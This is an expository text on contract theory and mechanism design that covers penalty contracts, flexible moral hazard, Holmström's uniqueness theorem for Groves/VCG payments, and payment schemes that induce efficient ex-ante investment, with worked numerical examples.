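Making the penalty more than thirty thousand times as severe reduces the loss only from 0.42 to 0.19. A rarer and harsher penalty always reduces the loss further, so no best contract exists. This is one reason Holmström put limits on pay.

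The scheme also depends on the agent's utility at very low incomes. If utility is the logarithm of income, even a penalty of 18.5 in utility leaves the agent with about a hundred-millionth of the flat wage. Harsher penalties take away only a tiny further fraction of that wage, but they reduce utility a lot. If utility is $2\sqrt{w}$, it can't fall below zero, so the principal soon reaches the largest possible penalty.

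The probability distribution of luck also matters. In Holmström's example with an exponential running time, $f_a/f = (x-a)/a^2$ never falls below $-1/a$, so even an immediate breakdown is only moderately strong evidence of slacking. Penalties for very short running times therefore impose risk whose cost does not shrink to zero.

### When the agent can choose any distribution

In the examples so far, the agent chose from a short list of actions or chose only how much effort to exert. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) lets the agent choose any probability distribution over a range of outputs, at a cost that depends on the distribution. A manager who can adjust projects, suppliers and safety margins separately might have roughly this freedom.

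The cost is assumed to be convex, meaning that a mixture of two distributions never costs more than the average of their costs. This is not restrictive, because an agent who can randomize will always produce a distribution at the lowest cost. For example, no payment scheme can induce the patch that costs 1.2, but its distribution is still implementable, because a bonus of 2 makes the repairer willing to toss the coin, which gives the same chance of a good year.

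Their main result also requires the cost to be smooth, so that it has no kinks as the agent shifts probability between outputs. Then every distribution is implementable. With only success and failure, the agent chooses the probability of success $p$ at a cost $C(p)$, and the condition is

$$U(s(\text{success})) - U(s(\text{failure})) = C'(p).$$

The reward for success equals the marginal cost of making success more likely. In the drawing of the three actions, the cost curve had a kink at the patch that cost 0.9, so any bonus from 1.8 to 2.2 would induce that choice. A smooth cost curve has only one slope at each point, so only one bonus can induce a given action.

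For any number of outputs, let $C'_\mu(x)$ be the rate at which costs rise as the agent moves a little probability from the lowest output to $x$, starting from the distribution $\mu$. A contract implements $\mu$ if and only if, for some constant $m$,

$$U(s(x)) = C'_\mu(x) + m$$

at the outputs that $\mu$ produces, and $U(s(x))$ is no larger than the right-hand side at the others. If two produced outputs violated this equation, the agent could gain by moving a little probability from one to the other. Convexity guarantees that when no small change pays, no large change does either, so the first-order approach is always valid here. Even without smoothness, Georgiadis and colleagues prove that some implementable distribution lies as close as one likes to any given one.

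Once the distribution is fixed, the principal can therefore choose only the constant $m$, and limited liability determines its lowest value. The principal cannot also adjust pay to reflect the evidence each output provides about effort. In the standard model, slacking changes the probabilities of all outputs in one particular pattern, and the best contract bases pay on evidence of that pattern. A fully flexible agent can slack in any pattern, so the contract has to deter each one separately.

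If shifting probability toward higher outputs never lowers the agent's cost, pay must also rise with output, at least among the outputs that occur. If a lower output paid more than a higher one, the agent could shift probability from the higher to the lower and earn more at no extra cost. Stole's contract, which paid 23 for the worst outcome and 7 for the middle one, was possible only because the agent could not make such a shift.

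Even with flexibility, the principal may choose an inefficient action. Suppose a risk-neutral agent with limited liability chooses the probability of success $p$ at cost $p^2$, and success is worth 1 to the principal. The efficient choice is $p = 1/2$, which gives total welfare of 1/4. To induce a given $p$, the principal must pay $2p$ for success, so profit is $p - 2p^2$, which is highest at $p = 1/4$. Total welfare is then 3/16, of which the agent gets 1/16 as a rent.

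Georgiadis and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may have only limited flexibility, and that their tools do not apply to most versions of Holmström's 1979 model. Their pay formula holds only if the agent can make any small change to the chosen distribution. A repairer who cannot influence power surges cannot make every small change to the joint distribution of surges and breakdowns, so the result does not show that the record of surges is worthless.

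*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) adds private information. A risk-neutral agent knows whether their costs are high or low, but the principal does not. The agent chooses between two contracts. Each has a *power*, how steeply pay rises with the effort an output requires, and a *range*, the set of outputs for which it offers the full incentive. The power determines the agent's total effort, and the range limits the outputs the agent will aim for.

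A narrow range can be useful even though it rules out distributions the principal would otherwise like. If the high-cost agent's contract pays less for very high outputs, a low-cost agent has less reason to pretend to have high costs. Liu proves that the principal should offer everyone a single contract with a full range, exclude some high outputs from the high-cost agent's contract, or exclude some low outputs from the low-cost agent's contract. If the effort needed to produce an output rises at an increasing rate, the single contract is optimal exactly when a principal who knew the agent's costs would give the high-cost agent a contract with no more power than the low-cost agent's.

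## Which payments make people report their valuations truthfully

So far the principal has known what each result is worth but could not see the action. Now suppose that everyone can see the decision, but each person's value for it is private. For example, the residents of a street may be deciding whether to build a playground. They should build it if its total value to them exceeds its cost, but they cannot find this out just by asking. If the answers do not affect what people pay, anyone who wants the playground will exaggerate. If people pay in proportion to the value they state, they will understate it.

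Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979) is about payments that remove these reasons to lie. Its theorem is about reports, not hidden effort, and it neither extends nor uses the informativeness principle. Nobody in the model takes a hidden action, so there is no hidden effort for a signal to give evidence about. Luck plays no part, and an extra unit of money is always worth the same to everyone, so there is no risk to share. Connecting the theorem to effort takes further arguments, both for people who work before they report and for an agent with several principals.

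### Groves payments

Let $D$ be the set of possible decisions. Participant $i$'s *valuation* $v_i$ gives the value in money, $v_i(d)$, that they place on each decision $d$. Their utility is $v_i(d) + t_i$, where $t_i$ is the payment they receive (negative if they pay). Each participant reports a valuation $w_i$, which may be false. An *efficient decision rule* $d^*$ chooses the decision with the highest total reported value, $\sum_j w_j(d)$. The payments are *truthful* if each participant does best by reporting their true valuation, whatever the others report.

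In 1973 the economist Theodore Groves introduced payments of the form

$$t_i(w) = \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(d^*(w)) + h_i(w_{-i}),$$

where $w_{-i}$ stands for the reports of everyone except $i$. The participant receives what the decision is worth to the others, according to their reports, plus an amount $h_i$ that the participant's own report cannot change.

The proof that these payments are truthful is short. A participant with the true valuation $v_i$ who reports $w_i$ gets

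$$v_i(d^*(w_i,w_{-i})) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(d^*(w_i,w_{-i})) + h_i(w_{-i}).$$

$i$'s report affects this sum only through the decision. The first two terms add up to the total value of the decision, with $i$'s true valuation included. If $i$ reports honestly, the rule chooses the decision that maximizes this total.

Each participant, like a risk-neutral agent who buys the project, receives total welfare minus an amount they cannot influence. Holmström credits the first general proof to Groves and Loeb in 1975. Edward Clarke had already proved the result in 1971 for valuations described by a single number.

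Clarke's choice of $h_i$ is the best known. It subtracts the highest total value the others could have had if $i$ did not exist:

$$h_i(w_{-i}) = -\max_{d}\sum_{j\neq i} w_j(d).$$

In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays for the loss they cause the others. In an auction of one object, the winner pays the second-highest bid, because the second-highest bidder would otherwise have won the object. Economists include William Vickrey in the name because he studied this auction before Clarke and Groves studied the general scheme.

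### When the charge is free and when it is fixed

Suppose the playground would cost the other residents 4 in total, after subtracting what it is worth to them. It should be built if the remaining resident values it at more than 4. All reports that lead to the playground must carry the same charge, $c$, since otherwise the resident would always choose the cheapest of them. Let the resident pay nothing if the playground isn't built.

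Suppose the resident's value can only be 0 or 10. Truthful reporting is optimal if a resident with a value of 10 is willing to have the playground at the charge $c$, so $10 - c \ge 0$, and a resident with a value of 0 gains nothing from it, so $0 - c \le 0$. Any charge from 0 to 10 satisfies both conditions.

If every value between 0 and 10 is possible, a resident who values the playground at 4.01 must be willing to pay the charge, and one who values it at 3.99 must not gain by paying it, so the charge lies between 3.99 and 4.01. The same argument works for values as close to 4 as we like, so the charge must be exactly 4. This is the Groves charge, because building the playground lowers the others' total value by 4.

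A smaller gap in the possible values leaves less freedom. If the resident's value lies between 0 and 3 or between 6 and 10, the charge can be anything from 3 to 6. If the only gap is between 1 and 2, the charge must still be 4. But the scheme has to work for every report the others might make. If they reported a total cost of 1.5, any charge from 1 to 2 would lead the resident to report truthfully.

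Brown University's lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020) give an example of an auction in which every bidder's value is a whole number. A single highest bidder can pay the second-highest bid plus one half, as long as the winner of a tie pays their own bid. If a bidder's value is above the highest rival bid, it is above it by at least 1, so the bidder still gains from winning. Adding a third or a quarter would also work.

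### Holmström's theorem

These examples raise the question of how much the designer must know about people's valuations before payments other than Groves payments become truthful. The *domain* $V_i$ is the set of valuations that participant $i$ might have. Any payment can be written in the Groves form if $h_i$ may depend on $i$'s own report, so the question is for which domains truthfulness rules out this dependence.

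Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only Groves payments work if every valuation is possible. Such a large domain helps rule out other payments because it includes participants who would lie under them. Suppose that one report leads to decision A and another to decision B, and that $h_i$ is higher by 1 after the first report. Consider a participant whose valuation makes total welfare one half higher under B than under A, and far lower under every other decision. An honest report leads to B. By switching to the report that leads to A, the participant loses one half through the decision but gains 1 through $h_i$, so they will lie.

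This argument needs a participant with an odd valuation, one that is far higher for two decisions than for all the others. If the decision is the size of a park, the designer may be sure that nobody's valuation has two separate spikes. Green and Laffont also covered the domain of all continuous valuations, and Walker (1978), in *A Note on the Characterization of Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences*, covered concave ones, for which each increase in size adds less value than the last. Narrower domains might still have allowed new payment schemes.

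Holmström proved that most of them do not. If the domain is *smoothly connected*, every truthful scheme with an efficient decision rule consists of Groves payments. Smoothly connected means that one can turn any valuation $v_i$ into any other valuation $v_i'$ gradually, without leaving the domain. More exactly, for any reports by the others there must be a family of valuations $v_i(d;y)$ in $V_i$, with $y$ running from 0 to 1, such that

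- the family starts at $v_i$ when $y = 0$ and ends at $v_i'$ when $y = 1$,
- the value of each decision $d$ has a derivative with respect to $y$ everywhere along the path,
- this derivative never exceeds some number $K$ in size, at least for the decisions that the rule chooses somewhere along the path.

A path made of several such pieces also works. The interval from 0 to 10 contains a path between 0 and 10, but the set containing only those two values does not.

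### The lemma behind the theorem

Fix the others' reports and follow one such path. Let $y$ be the participant's true position on it and $m$ the position they report. Write $f(m,y)$ for the total value of the resulting decision, using the true valuation, and $g(m)$ for the value of $h_i$ after the report $m$. (Here $f$ is not a probability density, as it was in the contracts.) We know two things:

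1. Because the decision rule is efficient, $m = y$ maximizes $f(m,y)$.
2. Because the payments are truthful, $m = y$ also maximizes $f(m,y) + g(m)$.

The lemma is that $g$ must then be constant if $f$ changes with $y$ at a rate of at most $K$. So $h_i$ is the same at both ends of the path. Since a path joins any two valuations in the domain, $h_i$ cannot depend on the participant's own report.

If all the functions are smooth, the proof takes one line. The first fact implies that the derivative of $f$ with respect to $m$ is zero at $m = y$, and the second implies the same for $f + g$, so $g'(y) = 0$. Suppose, for example, that a participant values a park of size $d$ at $yd$ and that it costs the others $d^2/2$. The efficient size is $y$, and a participant who reports $m$ produces a total value of $ym - m^2/2$. Charging the participant $m^2/2$ makes an honest report best for them, whereas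 charging $m^2$ would lead them to report $y/2$.

However, this shortcut assumes that the decision and the payments change smoothly with the report. The decision about the playground jumps from no to yes at 4, and an unknown payment scheme may not be differentiable. Holmström's proof instead examines how an honest participant's payoff changes with their *true* valuation, because this payoff varies much more smoothly.

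Let $A(y) = f(y,y)$ be the total value under honesty, and let $B(y) = f(y,y) + g(y)$. Take two positions $y$ and $z$ with $A(y) \ge A(z)$. A participant at $z$ cannot do better by reporting $y$, so $f(y,z) \le A(z)$, and therefore

$$A(y) - A(z) \;\le\; f(y,y) - f(y,z) \;\le\; K\,|y - z|.$$

The last step uses the limit on how fast $f$ changes when only the truth changes. So $A$ cannot change faster than $K$ per unit, which means it is *Lipschitz*. The same argument works for $B$, because the report is the same in both terms and $g(y)$ cancels. Since $g = B - A$, $g$ cannot change faster than $2K$ per unit.

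A Lipschitz function has a derivative *almost everywhere*, meaning at all points except a set of total length zero. Choose a position $y$ strictly between 0 and 1 at which both $A$ and $B$ have derivatives. Keep the report fixed at $y$ and let the truth $z$ vary around it. Then

$$f(y,z) - A(z) \;\le\; 0, \qquad f(y,z) + g(y) - B(z) \;\le\; 0,$$

because a fixed report can never beat an honest one, and both expressions are exactly zero at $z = y$. Each of them is therefore at a peak there, so its derivative is zero. This means that $A'(y)$ and $B'(y)$ both equal the rate at which $f(y,z)$ changes with $z$ at that point. They are equal to each other, and $g'(y) = B'(y) - A'(y) = 0$.

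So $g$ has a zero derivative almost everywhere and, because it is also Lipschitz, it is constant. We need the Lipschitz property because a function that jumps once also has a zero derivative almost everywhere. For example, a charge of 5 for the playground makes $g$ fall from 0 to −1 as the reported value passes 4, and a resident with a true value of 4.50 would then deny wanting the playground.

This proof starts from the fact that a truthful report is better than every other report, and derives a consequence. A large deviation therefore cannot invalidate the proof, as one can invalidate the first-order approach.

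### Why convex domains are covered

Because a convex domain contains every weighted average of its members, the path between two valuations can be a straight line:

$$v_i(d;y) = (1-y)\,v_i(d) + y\,v_i'(d).$$

Its derivative with respect to $y$ is $v_i'(d) - v_i(d)$, which exists everywhere. If there are finitely many decisions, this difference is bounded. If there are infinitely many, it may be unbounded over $D$, so one has to check that it is bounded over the decisions the rule chooses.

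Holmström proves this by contradiction. The intuition is that as $y$ rises, the participant's valuation moves from $v_i$ toward $v_i'$, so the rule moves toward decisions that $v_i'$ favors more strongly relative to $v_i$. The difference $v_i'(d) - v_i(d)$ is therefore lowest for the decision chosen at the start of the path and highest for the one chosen at the end. Both values are finite, so the difference is bounded along the whole path.

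The convexity condition applies to the set of valuations, and each valuation can have any shape. The set of all continuous valuations is convex, because the average of two continuous functions is continuous. The set of all concave valuations and the much smaller set of concave quadratic ones are also convex. The results of Green and Laffont and of Walker are therefore special cases. Even a designer who knows that everyone's valuation is concave and quadratic has no truthful alternative to Groves payments.

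### The cost of having no alternative

Holmström considered this bad news because Groves payments need not add up to zero, so the group may need money from outside or have to give some away.

Suppose two residents must pay for a playground that costs 10, and each may value it at anything from 0 to 10. If their values are 8 and 6, they should build it. With Clarke's payments, the first resident pays the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover, which is $10 - 6 = 4$. The second pays $10 - 8 = 2$. Together they pay 6, which is 4 less than the playground costs.

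The shortfall equals the net benefit of the playground, or zero if it isn't built. To cover it exactly through $h_1$ and $h_2$, including the missing 4, we would have to split it into one amount that depends only on the first resident's value and another that depends only on the second's. Suppose each resident values the playground at either 4 or 8. The shortfall is 0 if both values are 4, 2 if they differ, and 6 if both are 8. If the split were possible, the shortfalls in the two cases with equal values would add up to the same total as those in the two cases with different values, but $0 + 6$ is not $2 + 2$. So no Groves payments can balance the budget here, and because the domain is convex, no other truthful payments can do so with an efficient decision.

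Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet weakened the truthfulness requirement so that honesty need only be best on average when everyone else is honest, which makes it possible to balance the payments. Holmström notes that such payments must still equal Groves payments on average if the participants' valuations are independent, which is a weaker form of uniqueness.

### A counterexample with a kink

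Holmström also gave an example of a domain that has no gaps but still allows other payments. It involves two participants, and the first participant's valuation has a kink at the efficient decision. The following version uses simple numbers.

Two people share an office. The first has an ideal temperature somewhere between 18 and 24 degrees, and each degree above or below it is a loss worth 1 in money. The second gains 0.50 for each extra degree. Moving away from the first person's ideal therefore loses more than it gains, so the efficient temperature is always that ideal. Groves payments would give the first person 0.50 for each extra degree, but that person will report honestly with any payment per degree between −1 and 1, including zero. Lying to move the temperature by one degree loses them comfort worth 1 and brings in at most 1.

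The domain is connected, because the ideal temperature can move gradually from 18 to 24, but it is not smoothly connected. The first person's value for a setting of 20 rises as the ideal approaches 20 from below and falls once the ideal passes it, with a kink at 20 where the derivative does not exist. Each setting has only one such kink, but it is always at the ideal for which the rule chooses that setting. The proof of the lemma therefore fails at every point on the path.

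Adding the missing averages to the domain restores uniqueness. Suppose a person's valuation is three quarters that of someone with an ideal of 20 and one quarter that of someone with an ideal of 22. This person loses 0.50 at 20 degrees and 1.50 at 22. The colleague gains 1 from moving from 20 to 22 degrees, so the two settings have the same total value. A slightly different mixture would make one setting or the other efficient. For people with mixtures on either side of this tie to report truthfully, the payment for the two-degree change must be exactly 1, or 0.50 per degree.

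Allowing only whole-degree settings would have the same effect. The efficient setting would then switch from 20 to 21 when the first person's ideal is 20.25, because the extra degree adds $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.50$ to that person's discomfort. For people with ideals just above and below 20.25 to report truthfully, the payment for the extra degree must again be 0.50. The counterexample depends on a continuous range of decisions, so that every possible ideal has its own kink.

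### Later conditions for uniqueness

With finitely many decisions, a connected domain is enough to fix the differences between charges, even if the path is not smooth. The proof in the Brown University notes applies the argument about 3.99 and 4.01 to pairs of decisions. Call two decisions close if a tiny change in the participant's valuation can switch the rule from one to the other. Because the participant must be willing to report truthfully on both sides of the switch, the difference between the two charges is fixed. If the domain is connected, a chain of close decisions links any two decisions, so the designer can only raise or lower all the charges together. *A non-differentiable approach to revenue equivalence* (Chung and Olszewski, 2007) gives the exact condition for finitely many decisions, which is slightly weaker than connectedness.

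*Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2009) represents the requirements for truthful reporting as a network and uses it to test whether a given decision rule's payments are unique, apart from a constant. The test works for any set of decisions, and the rule need not be efficient. Truthful reporting limits how much more a participant can pay for one decision than for another, either directly or through a chain of other decisions. Payments are unique if, for every pair of decisions, the limits in the two directions sum to zero. When the resident's value is 0 or 10, the charge can be at most 10 higher with the playground than without it, and at most 0 higher without it than with it. These limits sum to 10, so the designer can choose the difference between the two charges from a range 10 wide. When every value is possible, the limits are 4 and −4, so the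 difference must be 4.

Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, returned to efficient rules and found a condition that, under some regularity assumptions, is necessary and sufficient for Groves payments to be the only truthful ones. The condition allows certain kinks. Consider the decision that is efficient for a participant's true valuation, and let the valuation change a little while the decision stays fixed. The total value of the fixed decision cannot exceed the highest possible total value, and the two are equal at the starting point. If the highest total value changes smoothly there, the value of the fixed decision can have a downward kink, like the peak of a roof, because a roof fits under a smooth curve, but not an upward kink, like the bottom of a V. Carbajal's condition rules out the roof, so the value must change smoothly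 too, which leaves only Groves payments as truthful. The office thermostat violates the condition because the first person's comfort is roof-shaped at every ideal temperature.

The condition holds if the participant's private information is a point in an open, bounded, convex set and the value of each decision is a convex function of that point. This includes the common model of a buyer who values a quantity $q$ of a good at $\theta q$, where only the buyer knows $\theta$.

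Yoon (2021), in *The Uniqueness of Dynamic Groves Mechanisms on Restricted Domains*, extends Carbajal's result to groups that make a new decision in every period while their valuations change. Today's report affects which decisions people face later, so honesty can no longer be best whatever the others do. Yoon therefore requires only that honesty be best when the others are honest, in each period and for every current set of valuations. To prove the result, Yoon considers a participant who lies once and then reports, in each later period, what someone with the false valuation would have reported. This participant looks the same as an honest one with that valuation, so the whole sequence of decisions behaves like a single decision, and the earlier argument applies.

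### Using gaps to raise revenue

Designers sometimes know that a domain has gaps. For example, a seller of development rights may know that a company will bid at least \$10 million in San Francisco or in New York, but not in both. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) shows how to use such knowledge to charge as much as possible while keeping the decision efficient, the bidders honest and everyone willing to take part. Revenue is a concern because VCG payments can be very low.

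They first point out that a gap in the combined domain does not always give the seller any freedom in choosing payments. Suppose an object's quality, which the seller does not know, determines whether the bidders' values are all close to a high number or all close to a low one. The other bids then reveal which case applies. Given those bids, each bidder's remaining domain is a single interval, and only Groves payments work.

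If the domain still has a gap after the seller sees the other bids, a truthful scheme can use a different $h_i$ for each connected piece of the domain. It can also assign one $h_i$ to each decision. Holmström's theorem still applies within each piece, so $h_i$ cannot vary with the bid there.

In one example, a seller has two items, A and B. The first bidder wants only one of them. The seller knows that this bidder values that item at 4 or more, but doesn't know which item it is. The second bidder offers 3 for B, and the third offers 1 for A. Suppose the first bidder wants A and values it at 5. The efficient decision then gives A to the first bidder and B to the second.

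VCG payments charge the first bidder 1, because the third bidder loses an item worth 1. A scheme from earlier work charges more by comparing the bidder with the least valuable bidder the domain allows, instead of with no bidder. If the first bidder valued only B, at 4, total value would be $4 + 1 = 5$, the lowest possible. The others get 3 under the efficient decision, so the charge is $5 - 3 = 2$. This is the most that a truthful and efficient seller can charge when the domain is connected. This domain is not connected, and the seller can charge 4 for whichever item the first bidder wins. Every bidder in the domain would pay 4 for the item they want, and none has a reason to claim to want the other one.

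The seller has to charge less if bidders may value both items. Suppose the domain also includes a bidder who values A at 4 and B at 5. Giving this bidder A is efficient because the total value is then $4 + 3 = 7$, compared with $5 + 1 = 6$ if they get B. But if both items cost 4, the bidder gains nothing from A and 1 from B, and will claim to want B. To keep the bidder honest, the seller has to lower the price of A to 3.

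Prasad and colleagues prove that one scheme charges the most in every case, and that finding it amounts to finding shortest paths in a network. The network has a point for each decision and one for staying out. The length of a link is the limit that honesty or willingness to take part places on $h_i$. For A, the direct link from staying out has length 7, while the route through B has length $5 + 1 = 6$. The shorter route determines $h_i$, so $h_i = 6$, and subtracting the 3 that the others get gives the price of 3. If the domain consists of a few connected pieces, the network can have one point for each piece instead of one for each decision, which makes it far smaller in auctions with many items. Working out the lengths of the links may still be hard, and they leave that problem open.

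## Payments that induce efficient effort before reports are made

In the playground example, nobody could change what the playground was worth to them. But people can often change what a decision is worth before they report. For example, a company may develop a product before it bids for a factory to make it in. The designer usually can't see such effort or its cost, so the payments must lead people to choose the right effort as well as to report truthfully.

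### Effort that changes only one's own valuation

Suppose two companies bid for a workshop in a second-price auction. One values it at 6. The other values it at 5, but would value it at 10 after buying suitable machines. This second company would lose the auction without the machines, but if it buys them, it wins, pays 6 and gains 4 before paying for the machines. It will therefore buy them if they cost less than 4. This is efficient because the machines also raise the total value of the best decision by 4, from 6 to 10.

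The same holds for all Groves payments. Let $c_i(a_i)$ be the cost of participant $i$'s action, and let $W(v)$ be the total value of the efficient decision when the valuations are $v$. An honest participant gets

$$W(v) + h_i(v_{-i}) - c_i(a_i).$$

If the action changes only $v_i$, it cannot change $h_i$. Changing the action therefore changes the participant's payoff and total welfare after costs by the same amount. If luck also affects the valuations, these changes are equal on average.

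In a *hold-up problem*, people invest too little in a relationship because they expect the others to take part of the return in later bargaining. In *Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem*, Rogerson (1992) studied people who invest and then have to agree on a collective action, and proved that first-best solutions exist under various assumptions about who knows what. According to Tomoeda (2018), in *Efficient Investments in the Implementation Problem*, this result covers every scheme with efficient decisions in which each person does best on average by being honest when the others are honest.

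Effort can also go into finding out what something is worth, as when a company pays for a survey before bidding. Bergemann and Välimäki proved in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design* (2002) that VCG payments lead to efficient spending on information, as well as efficient decisions, if nobody's information affects what the decision is worth to others. *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025) proves that, among two-stage schemes for bidders who must pay to learn their values, the ones that earn the seller the most also maximize expected welfare, and that they use a second-price auction.

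Truthfulness is also necessary if the designer doesn't know which investments people can make. *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns* (Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers, 2015) shows that a scheme with efficient decisions induces efficient investment if and only if it is truthful. If the scheme is slightly untruthful or inefficient, the loss from bad investments is correspondingly small.

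However, that loss is an absolute amount and can be a large share of total welfare. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, restated here for a truck with room for 10 crates. Load A has 4 crates and is worth 0.01 to its owner, load B has 6 crates and is worth 1, and load C has 5 crates and is worth 0.5. If one load makes up at least 99% of the total value, the truck carries only that load. Otherwise it carries the most valuable combination that fits. This rule always achieves at least 99% of the possible value, and it is truthful if each owner pays the lowest value at which the truck would still carry their load.

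A and B fit together, so A's owner pays nothing. Suppose this owner can spend 200 to raise the load's value to 200.02, a net gain of 0.01. The truck then leaves B behind, and total welfare after costs falls from 1.01 to 0.02. The loss comes from raising the value of a load the truck was already carrying. Akbarpour and colleagues prove that rules without this kind of side effect guarantee the same share of the possible welfare with investment as without it.

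Even exact Groves payments may not lead people to the best combination of investments. Suppose two bidders both value an object at 0. The first can spend 4 to raise their own value to 10, and the second can spend 4 to raise theirs to 9. Total welfare is highest, at 6, if only the first invests. But if the first expects the second to invest, they would have to spend 4 and then pay 9 to win an object worth 10 to them, so they don't invest. The second then invests, and neither can gain by changing their decision, although welfare is only 5.

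Tomoeda proves that no scheme with efficient decisions can always rule out inefficient equilibria if people can invest only before the decision. If they can also invest afterwards at the same cost, it is better to wait until they know the decision. Some schemes then make every equilibrium efficient, at least when the participants know each other's costs. These schemes must be *commitment-proof*, meaning that nobody gains by spending 1 in advance for every 1 added to their valuation. Truthful schemes are commitment-proof because such spending affects a participant's payoff in the same way as exaggerating their valuation. Some schemes that balance the budget are too.

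### Effort that changes other people's valuations

Suppose a bidder who values an object at 10 faces a rival who values it at 6 in a second-price auction. The bidder wins, pays 6 and gains 4. By spending 1, perhaps to hire away the rival's best engineer, the bidder could lower the rival's value to 2. The price would fall by 4, leaving the bidder 3 better off and the seller 4 worse off. The same bidder would still get the object, so total welfare would fall by the 1 spent.

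This happens because the bidder's action can change the amount that Clarke's payments subtract, although the bidder's report cannot.

The same payments give people no reason to help each other. Suppose the rival values the object at 12 and the bidder could raise this to 15 with advice that costs 1. The advice would raise total welfare by 2, but the bidder would not give it because they would lose the auction either way.

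Matsushima and Noda (2020) study such actions in general in *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments*, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* as Matsushima and Noda (2023). In their model, the designer first commits to a decision rule and a payment scheme, and each participant then takes a hidden action. Together, the actions determine the probabilities of the *states*, each of which specifies everyone's valuation and perhaps some public information. The participants learn their own valuations and report them, and the designer carries out the decision and the payments. Everyone is risk-neutral, and there are finitely many states.

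Suppose that two payment schemes with the same decision rule both induce a participant to take the same action. Let $z(\omega)$ be the difference between the participant's payments under the two schemes in state $\omega$. Let $q(\omega)$ be the rate at which the probability of $\omega$ changes as the participant changes the action slightly in some direction. Under both schemes a small change does not pay, so it cannot change the average difference between the payments:

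$$\sum_\omega z(\omega)\,q(\omega) = 0.$$

Each independent direction in which the participant can change the probabilities adds another equation of this kind, and so leaves less choice of payments.

Suppose a bidder always values an object at 12, while a rival's value may be 2, 6 or 10. A scheme that charges the bidder the same price in all three states induces efficient effort, because the bidder gains nothing by changing the rival's value. Let $z_2$, $z_6$ and $z_{10}$ be the amounts another scheme adds to this price in these states.

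If the bidder can only shift probability from 6 to 2 and 10 equally, the equation is $z_2 + z_{10} = 2z_6$. A second-price auction adds 2, 6 and 10, which satisfies this equation because the shift does not change the average price. But if the bidder can also shift probability from 6 to 2 alone, there is a second equation, $z_2 = z_6$. The second-price auction violates it, and only adding the same amount in every state satisfies both equations.

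Economists also call the scheme with Clarke's payments the *pivot mechanism*. In Matsushima and Noda's version, the comparison is with the least valuable type of participant instead of with no participant. Matsushima and Noda prove that the mechanism generically fails to induce efficient actions, even if each participant can change the probabilities in only one direction. "Generically" means that it works only if the changes in the others' total value happen to cancel out on average, as in the shift from 6 to 2 and 10. They credit Krähmer and Strausz with proving this in 2007 for investments described by a single number.

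### The only scheme left when people can do many things

The scheme that Matsushima and Noda call *pure VCG* induces efficient effort whatever actions are available. It uses Groves payments with $h_i$ always equal to $-k_i$, where $k_i$ is a fixed fee. An honest participant then gets $W(v) - k_i - c_i(a_i)$, as if they had bought the whole project for $k_i$. Neither their report nor their action can change the fee, so if the others act efficiently, the participant does best to act efficiently too.

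In the auction with values of 10 and 6, the winner pays only the fee, and the loser receives 10 minus the fee. Lowering the rival's value to 2 now costs the winner 1 and gains the winner nothing. A losing bidder will give advice that costs 1 and raises the winner's value by 3, because the payment to the loser also rises by 3.

Matsushima and Noda show how to run such an auction. Everyone pays a fixed fee at the start. The price begins high and falls until someone takes the object. That bidder pays nothing more, and every other bidder receives the price at which the auction stopped. A bidder should wait while the price is above their value, since losing would then be worth more than the object. They should take the object when the price reaches their value, because waiting longer can only bring smaller compensation.

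Their uniqueness theorem states that no other scheme is fully efficient if the participants' action spaces are *rich*, meaning that each participant can change the probabilities of the states in every possible direction. With $N$ states there are $N-1$ independent directions, because the changes in probability must sum to zero. The only schemes that satisfy the resulting equations differ from pure VCG by a constant, which only changes the fee.

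Holmström's theorem about Groves payments has a similar conclusion but different assumptions. It requires a smoothly connected set of valuations and lets $h_i$ depend on the others' reports. Matsushima and Noda allow gaps between valuations but assume a wide choice of actions, which forces $h_i$ to be constant.

Richness is a strong assumption. If three participants each have ten possible valuations, there are 1,000 states, and each participant needs 999 independent ways to change the probabilities of those states. Matsushima and Noda acknowledge that people may not notice all their options. A designer who knows which actions people consider can use other schemes, but unlike pure VCG, these require the designer to know exactly how the actions affect the probabilities.

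Actions cannot be rich in this sense if they affect only the participant's own valuation and the valuations are independent. If a participant has ten possible valuations, actions can then change their probabilities in at most nine independent directions. If all nine are available, a scheme is fully efficient exactly when its payments equal Groves payments plus a constant, on average over the others' valuations. This is why the second-price auction is fully efficient when effort changes only the bidder's own value.

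The balanced scheme of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also works in this case. Each participant receives a payment equal to the average value that the others would get from the decisions the participant's report leads to. The others fund this payment in equal shares, so all the payments add up to zero. The scheme also deters a participant from combining the wrong effort with a false report, but the designer must know the probabilities of the valuations to calculate the payments.

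### The cost to the budget

Under pure VCG, the designer pays each participant the value of the decision to all the others. With $n$ participants, these payments add up to $(n-1)W$. The designer's revenue is therefore

$$\sum_i k_i - (n-1)\,W(v).$$

The budget surplus falls by $n-1$ whenever total value $W$ rises by 1. The fees cannot depend on the state, so they cannot balance the budget in every state unless $W$ is always the same.

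How much the designer can charge depends on when people can leave. Suppose that each of two bidders values an object at 0 or 10 with equal probability, independently of the other. The object is worth 10 to at least one of them with probability 3/4, so $W$ is 7.5 on average. If bidders can refuse to pay after they know the result, the fee must be zero, because otherwise they would leave when the object was worthless to both. With no fee, the seller loses 7.5 on average. Matsushima and Noda prove that the designer always runs a deficit on average if people can leave at this stage, actions are rich, efficient effort costs something, and in some state no decision is worth anything to anyone.

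If bidders can leave only before they know the other's value, the seller can charge each of them 5. A bidder with a value of 0 is still willing to stay because the other has a value of 10 half the time. The seller earns $10 - 7.5 = 2.5$ on average, the same as in a second-price auction. But the seller breaks even whenever anyone wants the object, and makes 10 when nobody does.

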